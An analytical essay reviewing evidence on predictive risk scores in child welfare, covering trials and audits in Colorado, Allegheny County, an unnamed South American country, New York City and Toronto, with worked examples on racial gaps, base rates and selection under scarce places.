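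The softer wording suits the data better. Only 3.6 percent of the children were recorded as Black, which is about 170 children, or 85 in each arm if they were split evenly. If teams would normally investigate half of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the arms. The samples for sex and income are much larger. The sample for ethnicity falls in between, as at least 17 percent of the children were Hispanic, but the records did not give the ethnicity of another 34 percent.

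Rittenhouse and colleagues published their article after the February revision but still cite a 2022 version for the claim that the tool reduced racial disparities. They note that the Colorado trial included few Black children, and present their own county, Allegheny, as the more diverse test. The Colorado trial's strengths are random assignment and an outcome that the agency does not control, while the Allegheny study's strength is that it includes enough Black families to measure a racial gap.

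A newer trial comes closer to combining these strengths. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where chance determined whether supervisors received a score with the usual case records. When supervisors received a score, foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later referrals fell. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened in decisions or outcomes, which is a weaker result than finding that they narrowed. It also shows that a score can lead an agency to remove more children, so a family with a high score has reason to care about the score's accuracy even if the racial gap stays the same.

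Evidence from a wider area is less certain because counties choose whether to adopt a tool. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting predictive tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent. The reductions were mainly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children. Investigators may have wrongly confirmed fewer cases, or they may have missed more real maltreatment.

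### How caseworkers talk about a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) looked for moments when a risk score changed somebody's mind, using transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 referrals, for about 12 minutes each on average. Only some teams, chosen at random, had access to the county's tool. Those teams were told to discuss the family's history and the new report, reach an initial view, and only then open the score.

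When the score matched their view, caseworkers noted this and continued. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, because they had to make a yes-or-no decision and these gave them no reason to choose either answer. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, but nobody discussed it.

When a very high or low score contradicted workers' judgment, they usually explained it away. They suspected that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to particular risks such as a parent's drinking, and they knew it had no information about the new report. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these explanations were sound, but others rested on mistakes about the tool. For example, several caseworkers wrongly assumed that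 it used parents' criminal records.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In the first, a team took uncertain evidence of physical abuse more seriously because of a score of 16. In the second, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling another referral about the same child. Both changes increased scrutiny. The researchers saw no case in which a team dropped an investigation because of a low score, though that is how the scores seem to have helped low-scoring Black children in the trial by Grimon and Mills.

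Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with so few referrals, they could have missed a fairly large one. By their estimate, a score ten points higher could multiply the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8. The meetings also took place soon after the tool's launch, when staff had little experience with it, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. A larger trial in the same county found that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

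The transcripts seem hard to reconcile with the trial by Grimon and Mills, in which seeing scores reduced injuries, but one difference is when teams saw the score. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had formed a view, and people tend to defend a view they have just stated. In the trial, a team member looked up the score after reading out the allegation, before the main discussion.

Grimon and Mills also found that a score can matter even when workers don't follow it. Teams that had scores were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children, but their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often distinguished new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history, which left the team more time to discuss the current allegation. The children these teams screened out later suffered less harm than those screened out by teams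 without scores, which suggests that the teams with scores were choosing better. Caseworkers in the two counties may have been equally unwilling to follow the score, but only those in one county received it early enough for it to affect their discussion.

Allegheny County's default gives the score more influence than it had in either Colorado county. Even so, staff accepted only 61 percent of the default investigations between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the county's Department of Human Services. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that a tool without a default may not have the same effect on racial gaps.

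### Workers alone, the score alone and both together

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed, which is compatible with the wider gap that Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated for the score alone, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had a score with staff who had none, while Cheng's team compared staff who had a score with the score by itself.

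Grimon and Mills made both comparisons in one county. To simulate decisions by score alone, they ranked the children whose scores had been hidden and selected the highest-scoring 30 percent, the same share that teams investigated. This rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without scores. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smallest when teams made the decisions and could see the scores, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

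It is harder to tell whether using the score alone would have protected children better, because nobody knows how an investigation would have affected the children whom teams did not investigate. Grimon and Mills therefore made assumptions that favoured the score. If a team had investigated a child but using the score alone would have meant no investigation, they assumed that skipping it would have done no harm. If using the score alone would have added an investigation, they tried a range of possible benefits. With realistic values for those benefits, teams that saw the scores still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

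A score with a large racial gap can narrow the racial gap in decisions. In a hypothetical county with 100 referrals about Black families and 100 about white families, a model gives high scores to 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families. Without seeing the scores, staff investigate 85 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 60 percent of the high-scoring white families, and 35 percent of the other families in each group. The county then shows staff the scores and makes investigation the default for high ones. Staff now investigate 90 percent of high-scoring families and 30 percent of the others, regardless of race. Investigations of Black families fall from 55 to 54 and those of white families rise from 40 to 42, so the gap narrows from 15 to 12 percentage points.

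| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 34 + 21 = 55 | 12 + 28 = 40 | 15 |
| Score alone (high scorers only) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff with the score | 36 + 18 = 54 | 18 + 24 = 42 | 12 |

The score alone has a racial gap of 20 points, wider than the 15-point gap in staff decisions made without it. Yet showing staff the score reduces their gap to 12 points, because they begin treating high-scoring white families as they already treated high-scoring Black families. Auditing the score alone and comparing staff decisions before and after its introduction would therefore give different but accurate results.

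Staff now treat Black and white families with the same score alike, so the remaining 12-point gap, unlike the original 15-point gap, comes entirely from the model giving high scores to twice as many Black families. The gap may be justified if those families' children really are in more danger. But if their scores are high because public agencies hold more records on them, as with the Harts and the Lanes, the county has replaced some of its screeners' inconsistency with a disparity that equal treatment at each score cannot remove.

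## Preventive help offered by score: a national alert system and a programme for newborns

Unlike Allegheny County's screening score, which affects only families who have been reported, some models score children whom nobody has reported, so that an agency can offer help before anything goes wrong. A high score is meant to benefit the child, as it would benefit a young person waiting for Chafee services. But these models are applied to whole populations to predict something that happens to very few children, which makes their accuracy easy to misread.

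### A national alert system and its target

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a system that scores 3.9 million children in a country in the Southern Cone, the southern end of South America. The paper does not name the country because of a confidentiality agreement. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the system in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for family policy. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Eticas had warned when the government announced the system that it would work as a poverty detector, so its auditors already had a view when they began.

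The model uses 280 factors about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings. They come from seven sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Every month the system produces a priority list for local childhood offices in pilot areas and suggests alerts for children in the top 5 percent of estimated risk.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, which is an administrative act, but officials present its output as the child's vulnerability. Of five candidate targets, the model predicted this one best, and the auditors concluded that the developers chose it for that reason and not because it was closest to harm. Some children suffer serious harm but never enter such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides against it or the agency never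 hears of them. The list therefore directs offices to children who resemble those who entered a programme in the past.

### What an AUC of 0.94 leaves out

The system's reported AUC, which measures how well a model ranks pairs of children, was 0.94. Childhood offices, however, receive alerts only for children who score above a cut-off. At that cut-off, the model flagged 73 percent of the children who were later separated and missed the other 27 percent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" will disregard a child who has no alert.

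A caseworker could also trust an alert too much. Suppose a country has a million children, and the authorities will separate 5,000 of them from their families. A model flags 73 percent of those 5,000 and 5 percent of the other children.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,650 | 49,750 | 53,400 |
| Not flagged | 1,350 | 945,250 | 946,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

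Only 3,650 of the 53,400 flagged children, about 7 percent, are true cases. In general, if r is the share of children who are later separated, d the share of them the model detects and f the share of other children it flags, then

true cases among flagged children = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

In the audited country, about 3 in 1,000 children were true cases. If the system issued alerts for 5 percent of all children and detected 73 percent of the true cases, about 4 percent of alerts would be correct.

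Strictly, the AUC does not depend on how common separation is, although the auditors write that its rarity inflates the AUC. That independence is why the AUC can mislead. If the authorities in the invented country separated 30 percent of children and the model kept the same detection and false alarm rates, 86 percent of flagged children would be true cases, but the AUC would not change.

The model is still useful. In the example, a flag raises a child's estimated chance of separation from 0.5 percent to 7 percent, which is a sensible reason to offer that family help first but a very poor reason to think the parents are dangerous.

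### Poor families and families with long files

The model predicted higher risk for parents who had less education or lived in municipalities with lower average incomes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see this as confirming Eticas's original warning. The auditors also compared how often the model predicted high risk for different groups.

| Children | High-risk predictions |
|---|---|
| A relative has been through the child protection agency | Almost 9 times as common as for other children |
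| Information about the mother on file | 2.2 times as common as without it |
| Information about the father on file | 0.35 times as common as without it |
| National citizens | 1.62 times as common as for foreign children |
| Indigenous children | About 1.3 times as common as for other children |

These figures show whom the model flags, but not whether it flags them wrongly. Poor children may be in more danger, and a relative's history with the agency may be a real warning sign. To show that the model overstates the risk for poor families, the auditors would have to compare its predictions with what happened to children at each income level, and they do not report that comparison.

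The case that the model overlooks families with few records is stronger. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they are probably missing from much of the linked data, and their low scores may reflect missing records. The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents from training and testing. The 0.94 and the 73 percent therefore don't apply to these children, although the system scores them every month.

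The developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predictions. Leaving status out only made this difference harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation. They do not know whether the ministry acted on any of their advice and assume the system is still running.

### Hello Baby's records and tiers

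Allegheny County launched Hello Baby, a programme for families with newborns, in September 2020. Almost 80 percent of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children under three, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023). In about half of these cases, nobody had reported the family beforehand, so better decisions at the hotline could not have helped. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) estimates that only 15 percent of children born in the county received any preventive services.

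Their model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a newborn from home before the age of three. They built it from 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015. The authorities removed 18 in every 1,000 of these children. Like the Latin American developers, they chose their target, removal, partly because the model predicted it well. They also wanted an outcome that required a court's involvement. The final model uses 59 of the 459 candidate factors.

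The candidate predictors came from birth certificates and records of child welfare, jail, criminal courts, juvenile probation, homelessness services and public housing. The developers left out race, which did not improve accuracy and worried community members. They also left out health records, because the county holds these only for people on Medicaid. Without health records, a parent's treatment for depression would no longer raise the Harts' score above the Lanes'.

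The developers meant to use only systems that are not means-tested, but those they considered included housing authority support, which serves people on low incomes. Anyone can have a record in the jail or homelessness systems, as TalkPoverty (2019) observed, but these records disproportionately involve poor people and people of colour.

The score sorts families into three tiers. In the original design, the highest-scoring 5 percent entered the Priority tier, where a social worker and an engagement specialist from Healthy Start, a community organisation, help with anything from nappies to eviction. The next 25 percent entered the Family Support tier and heard from a neighbourhood family centre. The Universal tier offers everyone else a website, a helpline and a texting service. By the developers' counts, the tiers differ strongly by income and race.

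| Tier | Share of all births | Medicaid paid for the birth | Non-White child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5% | 88% | 56% |
| Family Support | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| Universal | 70% | 9% | 17% |
| All births | 100% | 28% | 27% |

So the model identifies mostly poor families, even though it uses no Medicaid health records. The county may want this, because the programme helps families with rent and childcare.

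According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which retells a federally sponsored evaluation, the county later widened the Priority tier to scores of 19 and 20 and limited Family Support to scores of 17 and 18. Families can also enter either tier through a hospital referral. In 2023, the county introduced a second model for these referrals that does not need the birth certificate, so that help can start sooner.

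### Who opts out and who accepts

Mothers hear about Hello Baby in hospital and receive a postcard they can use to opt out. Unless they do, the county runs the model six weeks after the birth, according to *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025). Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". The services do begin only when a family agrees, but the county treats not opting out as consent to scoring, so a mother who never reads the postcard still gets a score. In its reply to two ethics reviews, Allegheny County DHS (2020) promised that opting out or refusing help would not affect a family's child welfare case.

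Between September 2020 and June 2023, the county identified 6,218 families for the upper two tiers, about a fifth of all births. Of these, 2,355 enrolled, but only 325 with a Priority provider. Allegheny County DHS says that many mothers hesitate because they fear that asking for help will bring in the child welfare system, and that offers of nappies and formula work best to persuade them. Enrolment rose from 24 to 37 percent of referred families after the county had a central outreach team make the first contact.

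Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby*, give separate figures for each tier in 2023.

| | Priority | Family Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach staff made contact | 79% | 66% |
| Enrolled, of those contacted | 41% | 22% |
| Went on to use services, of those enrolled | 36% | 30% |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that about 12 percent of Priority families and 4 percent of Family Support families used services such as case management. Most families the model selects receive little help, however well it ranks them.

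Help also often came late. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024), a set of slides by the programme's evaluators, reports that of 495 babies born in 2021 in the highest tier, 193 had an investigation or a foster placement before any contact with Hello Baby, while 115 had contact with Hello Baby first. The Priority services were still a pilot in about a quarter of the county then, so the figures for later births may be better.

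### Fewer investigations, but no fewer placements

In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared babies born after the launch with babies born in the county in earlier years. They found statistically strong evidence that investigations and confirmed investigations fell, but found no effect on foster placements. All three outcomes cover the first year of life, according to *Infants, Risk, and Well-Being* (Society for Social Work and Research, 2026), an outline of the conference session where they presented the work.

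This is encouraging but weak evidence that the programme protects children. The study has no comparison county, and the programme launched in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hello Baby also gave professionals somewhere else to send families. For example, hospitals now refer the families of babies exposed to drugs directly to Priority providers. Some of the fall in investigations may therefore reflect a change in who responds to concerns rather than a reduction in harm to children. That could still benefit parents who would otherwise have been investigated.

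The summary of results and the enrolment figures are not broken down by race or income, so it is unknown whether Black families, who are overrepresented in the upper tiers, accept the offer as often as white families or benefit as much.

### Whether removal is a biased target at birth

Among children given the top score by the hotline tool's first version, the authorities had removed Black children more often than white children. The pattern is reversed in Hello Baby's Priority tier. The table gives the tier's rates per 1,000 children, from Vaithianathan and colleagues.

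| Outcome | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by age three | 248 | 160 |
| Any of four recorded adversities | 404 | 382 |
| Died, from any cause | 20.0 | 18.3 |

The first row suggests that non-White families enter the top tier at a lower actual risk of removal than White families. The developers put more weight on the other two rows, where the differences are small, and conclude that both groups have similar needs. They argue that when a programme offers a benefit, fairness requires that the families it selects from each group have similar needs, even if it selects a larger share of one group. But the four adversities include an opened child welfare case and a mother's time in jail, so the practices of public agencies affect the adversities row too.

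Dinh (2021), in *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, studied the problem in a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, with Vaithianathan as one of two supervisors. The dissertation does not name the US jurisdiction it covers, but the number of births and candidate factors match Hello Baby's. Dinh separates the recorded outcome Y from the outcome of interest Y*, here abuse:

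Y = Y* + Δ

Δ is the error from using placement as a stand-in for abuse. If it is random, or the same for everyone, the model still ranks children correctly. Suppose two newborns each have a 6 percent risk of serious abuse, and the authorities already know the first one's family. If the authorities are slightly too ready to remove any child, the model might predict 8 percent for both newborns, and they still rank equally. If the authorities are too ready only with families they already know, the model can learn this from the family's history and predict 8 percent for the first newborn and 6 percent for the second. The first may then get a Priority place and the second may not, although they are in equal danger.

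Dinh looked for such an error by comparing placements with deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment among 48,034 Black and white children. Placement was a better indicator of these deaths for white children than for Black children. In the top tier, Black children were at lower risk of both placement and such deaths than white children. If these findings are right, some Black families are offered help ahead of white families whose children are in more danger.

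The full set of births contained only 93 such deaths and near-deaths, about 21 of them in the Priority tier, so a few cases either way could change a comparison by race. The dissertation makes a good case that the target could distort the ranking, but its evidence for the size of any distortion is tentative.

Models built for newborns in New Zealand raised a similar concern. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) reports that in one model, Māori children made up 69 percent of the top 5 percent of scores but 61 percent of children known to have suffered maltreatment by age two. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the model identifies too many Māori children. But even a model that estimated everyone's risk correctly could show such a gap, because many maltreated children come from the large population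 with lower scores, where Māori are a smaller share. A better test would compare maltreatment rates among Māori and other children with the same score.

### What a wrong flag costs

About 80 percent of the children in the Priority tier stayed with their families until at least age three. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider these false positives "unlikely to be harmful", because the family can decline help and the main drawback is that it may take a place another family needed more. Some of these families also need help even though their children stay with them. Nearly 40 percent of Priority families had at least one of the recorded adversities, such as homelessness.

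The developers add that any programme with limited places has to choose which families to serve. Children the model scored in the top 5 percent were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. The ratio was 2.8 for a similar number of births picked at random from those Medicaid had paid for, and 3.3 for babies of teenage mothers. A random draw from Medicaid births is a weak comparison, but programmes do use criteria this crude. The developers put the model's potential cost-effectiveness at seven times that of a poverty rule, provided that services work for families with such severe problems, which they concede hardly anyone has tested rigorously.

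Critics answer that the offer brings monitoring, since Healthy Start's workers, like most social workers, must report any abuse or neglect they observe. Allegheny County DHS runs both Hello Baby and child protection, although its web page, *Hello Baby*, describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services". The programme's score estimates the chance that child protection will remove the baby from the family.

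Vaithianathan and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Brett Drake and others, which found that any extra reporting of this kind is small, and note that the county trained Healthy Start's staff to avoid unnecessary reports. The countywide fall in investigations also counts against a large effect, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed in the county total because families who enrolled in the programme's first three years accounted for fewer than 8 percent of births. Comparing reports about enrolled families with reports about similar families who were never offered the programme would be more informative.

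Families with few records have the opposite problem. According to a staff guide (Allegheny County DHS, 2020), the county tries to match each birth certificate to its database and uses the service records if it finds a match. A family that has just moved to the county, or has always paid for help privately, may have few records there. The father's details were missing from 12.6 percent of the birth records the developers used.

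Only 3 percent of the removed children in the test data were in the Universal tier, which gets no personal outreach. That figure may understate how many at-risk children the model misses, because an agency seldom removes children from families it doesn't know about. The rates of death and near-death that the developers published suggest that the model misses more of them than the removal data indicate.

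| Tier | Share of births | Share of removals | Share of deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5% | 54% | 23% |
| Family Support | 25% | 43% | 54% |
| Universal | 70% | 3% | 24% |

The last column is based on 93 cases, and some were accidents that no home visitor could have prevented. Even so, about a quarter of the harm the county most wanted to prevent occurred in families who would have received only a postcard and a helpline number based on their scores. That proportion has probably grown, because the county has since cut the share of births that qualify for outreach by score from 30 to 20 percent.

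## Differences between places: New York City and Toronto

A family's address can affect its score in two ways. The model may use location as a factor, or officials may have watched some places more closely and left more records there. Differences in state reporting had the second effect on predictions of who would get help from Chafee services. In New York City, both effects may influence which families come under closer scrutiny.

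### How New York City picks cases for review

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) opens about 50,000 investigations a year. Its quality assurance unit has enough staff to review about 3,000 of them while they are still open, and since May 2018 ACS has used a predictive model to choose which ones. The city's *2021 Algorithmic Tools Reporting* lists the model as the Severe Harm Predictive Model, but ACS now calls it the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol tool.

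The model used by New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) predicts whether a child will have a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). About ten days into a case, the model scores every child involved, and the highest score is used for the whole case, as in Allegheny County. This target is closer to serious harm than removal from the home is, and it leaves out neglect, the type of allegation most closely tied to poverty. But it still depends on someone reporting the family again and on ACS investigators confirming the report.

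The city and The Markup emphasize different consequences of a high score. According to the city's disclosure, reviewers look for gaps in required documentation or practice, then follow up with the field office until staff have dealt with them. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman said these could include interviews with relatives and others who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with lawyers or clinical experts. Both accounts can be true, since filling a gap often means asking more questions. A review may protect a child whom a hurried investigator would have missed, but it may also prolong the ordeal for a family where nothing is wrong.

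ACS does not show the score to investigators or reviewers, which should make them less likely to look for evidence that confirms it. But anyone who knows how the unit selects cases can infer that a case under review scored high.

Kaufman said ACS had not studied how the reviews affect outcomes, including removals, because an experiment was not feasible. That reason is hard to accept given the randomized trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania. ACS could also compare cases just above the cut-off with nearly identical cases just below it, without randomizing.

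### Neighbourhood as one of 279 factors

The Markup obtained an internal technical audit of the model through a public records request. The model used 279 variables at the time. These included the family's borough, zoning area and community district. Others were the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, earlier injuries to a child, and the number and length of calls to the agency. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists the family's "financial resource management," whether the parent suffered abuse as a child, and past contact with ACS even when it led to no finding.

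The model did not use race, but ACS acknowledged in the audit that some variables "may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, ACS activity is concentrated in low-income neighbourhoods where most residents are not white. Citywide, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families.

A hypothetical example shows how location could raise a risk score even when the danger is the same. Suppose that in each of two districts, 4 percent of the children under investigation will suffer abuse in the next two years. ACS learns of and substantiates three-quarters of these cases in the first district, where teachers and clinics report readily, but only half in the second. The records then show abuse rates of 3 percent and 2 percent. A model that uses district as a factor will correctly predict these records, but it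 will wrongly rate children in the first district as being in more danger. Removing district from the model would help only partly, because families in the first district would also have more past reports on file.

Location may also help predict real risk. Poverty and violence vary between neighbourhoods and can put children at risk, so a difference in scores between Brownsville and the Upper East Side does not prove bias. To separate bias from real differences in risk, ACS would need a measure of harm that does not depend on its own investigations, such as the hospital records used in Colorado.

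Critics also objected that the model had been trained on old cases. The Markup dates these to 2013 and 2014, while NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) gives April 2014 to April 2016. ACS has since retrained the model on about 815,000 observations from 2012 to 2022. The newer disclosure describes the inputs only as ACS's own administrative data on past and current child welfare involvement. It does not list the factors, so the public cannot tell whether the model still uses neighbourhood.

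Retraining dealt with the age of the data but created two problems. First, the new data include more than four years in which ACS was already using the scores. Extra interviews in flagged cases may have led investigators to substantiate more abuse, which would raise the new model's scores for similar families. Or the reviews may have prevented abuse, which would lower those scores. Second, the test became easier. ACS tested the old model on investigations from the year after its training data ended, but tested the new one on cases from the same years as its training data.

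The update also extended the model's scoring to families on a track called CARES, which ACS uses instead of a standard investigation in a growing share of cases.

### Tests by race, disclosure and criticism

ACS concluded in its audit that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier rules, which considered factors such as whether the child was under one or the caretaker had misused drugs. Severe harm is rare, as separation was in the national alert system, so predictions for the flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", as ACS acknowledges.

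The audit, as quoted by Defector, "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". ACS attributes this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases" in the data. Real differences could explain why one group has higher scores on average, but they would not justify a model that was less accurate for one group.

Kaufman told The Markup that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias" and that the agency audits whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups and whether children with similar histories receive similar predictions. These checks are sensible, but neither would detect the problem in the invented districts, where the records result from unequal reporting.

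City law requires ACS to disclose the tool every year, and the disclosures have become more informative. They give the tool's purpose, target and training period, but not its weights or its accuracy by race. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the evidence her organisation receives from ACS suggests such tools are used. A parent therefore has no chance to point out that a record behind the score is wrong.

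That opportunity matters because of how ACS collects the records. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, an essay from October 2025, argues that information gathered from parents under coercive conditions may be faulty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in June 2025 that it was unclear how many cases the model was trained on and how thoroughly ACS had tested it. The retraining figures show the number of cases, but the extent of the testing is still largely unclear.

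ACS has mainly replied that the model only prioritises cases for staff to review and that people make every decision about a family. This is accurate, and it distinguishes the New York tool from a score that triggers an investigation by default. But the model determines which 6 percent of families receive a second round of attention from the agency.

In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, concluded that New York City had no effective framework for governing AI. His office's follow-up audit of August 27, 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented its three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had yet to finish its rules for approving AI tools and monitoring them for accuracy and bias. City & State (2026) called the progress "comparatively modest". These findings concern the city's general rules for AI, not the ACS model itself.

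ACS disclosed four algorithmic tools in 2024 and six in 2025. One of them helps allocate 100 housing vouchers that the city has set aside for families receiving preventive services. It ranks the families by their risk of applying to a homeless shelter. With so few vouchers, small differences in score can decide who gets one.

### A language model reads Toronto's case notes

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) argues that this kind of scarcity raises relative inequality between groups, and that a more accurate model raises it further. One of the paper's tests used 37,201 case notes on 583 families from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, written between 2022 and 2025.

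Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, labelled each note by whether it documented progress towards the goals the agency had set for the family. A family's risk score was the share of its notes labelled as not documenting progress, so a family with progress in 60 of its 100 notes scored 0.4. In an earlier study, child welfare professionals and researchers had checked the language model's labels on 6,031 notes.

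The researchers then compared families served by the agency's Inner Toronto and Outer Toronto teams. The average score was 0.443 for inner families (95 percent confidence interval 0.408 to 0.478) and 0.385 for outer families (0.363 to 0.406). This modest difference in averages became a large difference in the chance of selection when the researchers simulated an agency that gave extra support to only the highest scorers. With places for 5 percent of families, the agency would select 9.1 percent of inner families and 3.2 percent of outer families, a ratio of 2.8.

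### Why scarcity widens the ratio

Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with Group B's average at zero and Group A's 0.3 standard deviations higher. An agency selects everyone who scores above a cut-off. The fewer places it has to offer, the higher it must set the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in points | Ratio | Ratio with noisier scores |
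|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% | 50.0% | 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.347% | 0.135% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The ratio grows because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre. Its height at a distance x from the average is proportional to e^(−x²/2). If the cut-off is t and the gap between the averages is Δ, the cut-off lies t − Δ above Group A's average and t above Group B's. Dividing Group A's height at the cut-off by Group B's gives e^(tΔ − Δ²/2), which increases with t. Far from the centre, the share of a group beyond the cut-off is nearly proportional to the height there, so the ratio of selection rates grows similarly.

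To add accuracy, Moon and colleagues write the score Y as a mixture of true risk Z and random noise ε:

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

When ρ is 1, the score equals the true risk, and when ρ is 0 it is pure chance. Noise pulls the groups' average scores together, so the gap between them shrinks to ρΔ. For high cut-offs, the ratio D is then roughly

D ≈ C × e^(tρΔ)

where C changes little as the cut-off rises. The last column of the table uses ρ = 0.5. Because the noisy model selects more people by luck, the members of Group B have a better chance relative to Group A. The researchers describe imprecision as an unintentional "equity buffer".

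The mathematics is sound, but the practical effect is smaller than "exponentially" suggests, because the ratio grows exponentially with the cut-off, which itself rises slowly as the number of places falls. If the groups are equally large, moving the cut-off from 1 to 2 reduces the share of people selected from 20 percent to 3.4 percent, but raises the ratio only from 1.5 to 2.0. To reach a ratio of 10 with the same gap, the agency would need a cut-off almost eight standard deviations above Group B's average, which probably no living person would exceed. The near-total exclusion that the researchers warn of requires a much larger gap between the groups.

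The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. As the ratio in the table rises, the gap in percentage points falls from 11.8 to 0.2. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that absolute differences are always small when hardly anyone is selected. Their argument is reasonable if the question is how an agency divides the few places it has, but the absolute gap is more informative for counting how many families lose help because of the group they belong to.

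### What the Toronto data can support

The ratio of 2.8 rests on only about 29 selected families, or 5 percent of 583. The published selection rates imply that roughly 16 were inner families and 13 were outer families. A rough calculation puts the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between 1.4 and almost 6. The published intervals also imply that the two groups' average scores differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the gap in the example. Bell curves that far apart would give a ratio of only about 1.7 when 5 percent of families are selected. The remaining difference may be due to chance, or inner families' scores may be more spread out, which the simple theory does not allow for.

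The data come from one agency and two clusters of teams, so they cannot show why the averages differ. The researchers treat the gap as a sign of socioeconomic differences within Toronto, but the families also have different teams of caseworkers. If inner teams wrote more notes about phone calls and missed appointments, their families would score higher without being in greater difficulty. File length could matter too, because a family with five notes can reach a score of 0.8 by chance far more easily than one with a hundred. A short file may therefore be enough to put a family near the top of the list.

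The test of accuracy is even weaker. The researchers added random noise to the existing scores, rather than comparing a better model with a worse one, and found that the ratio fell. Adding the same noise to both groups will reduce almost any difference between them, so this result illustrates the theory but does not test whether real improvements in a child welfare model would widen a gap. A more accurate model could even narrow the gap if the old model had exaggerated the difference between the groups.

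A higher ratio is not necessarily unfair, either. In a second test, Moon and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for American breast cancer patients. When there were places for 5 percent of patients, their model selected 8.8 percent of Black patients and 4.5 percent of white patients. If those places meant faster treatment, and Black patients were in fact more likely to die, few people would want to add noise to make the selection rates more equal.

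The mechanism is most worrying when part of the gap comes from the records. Suppose that heavier reporting in one part of New York raises families' scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, even though their children are in no more danger. An average error of that size would be easy to overlook, but at a cut-off that selects about 6 percent of cases, it would make those families about a fifth more likely to face a review. An agency that checks only average errors by group can therefore miss a bias that matters among the highest-scoring cases, which are the only ones it acts on.

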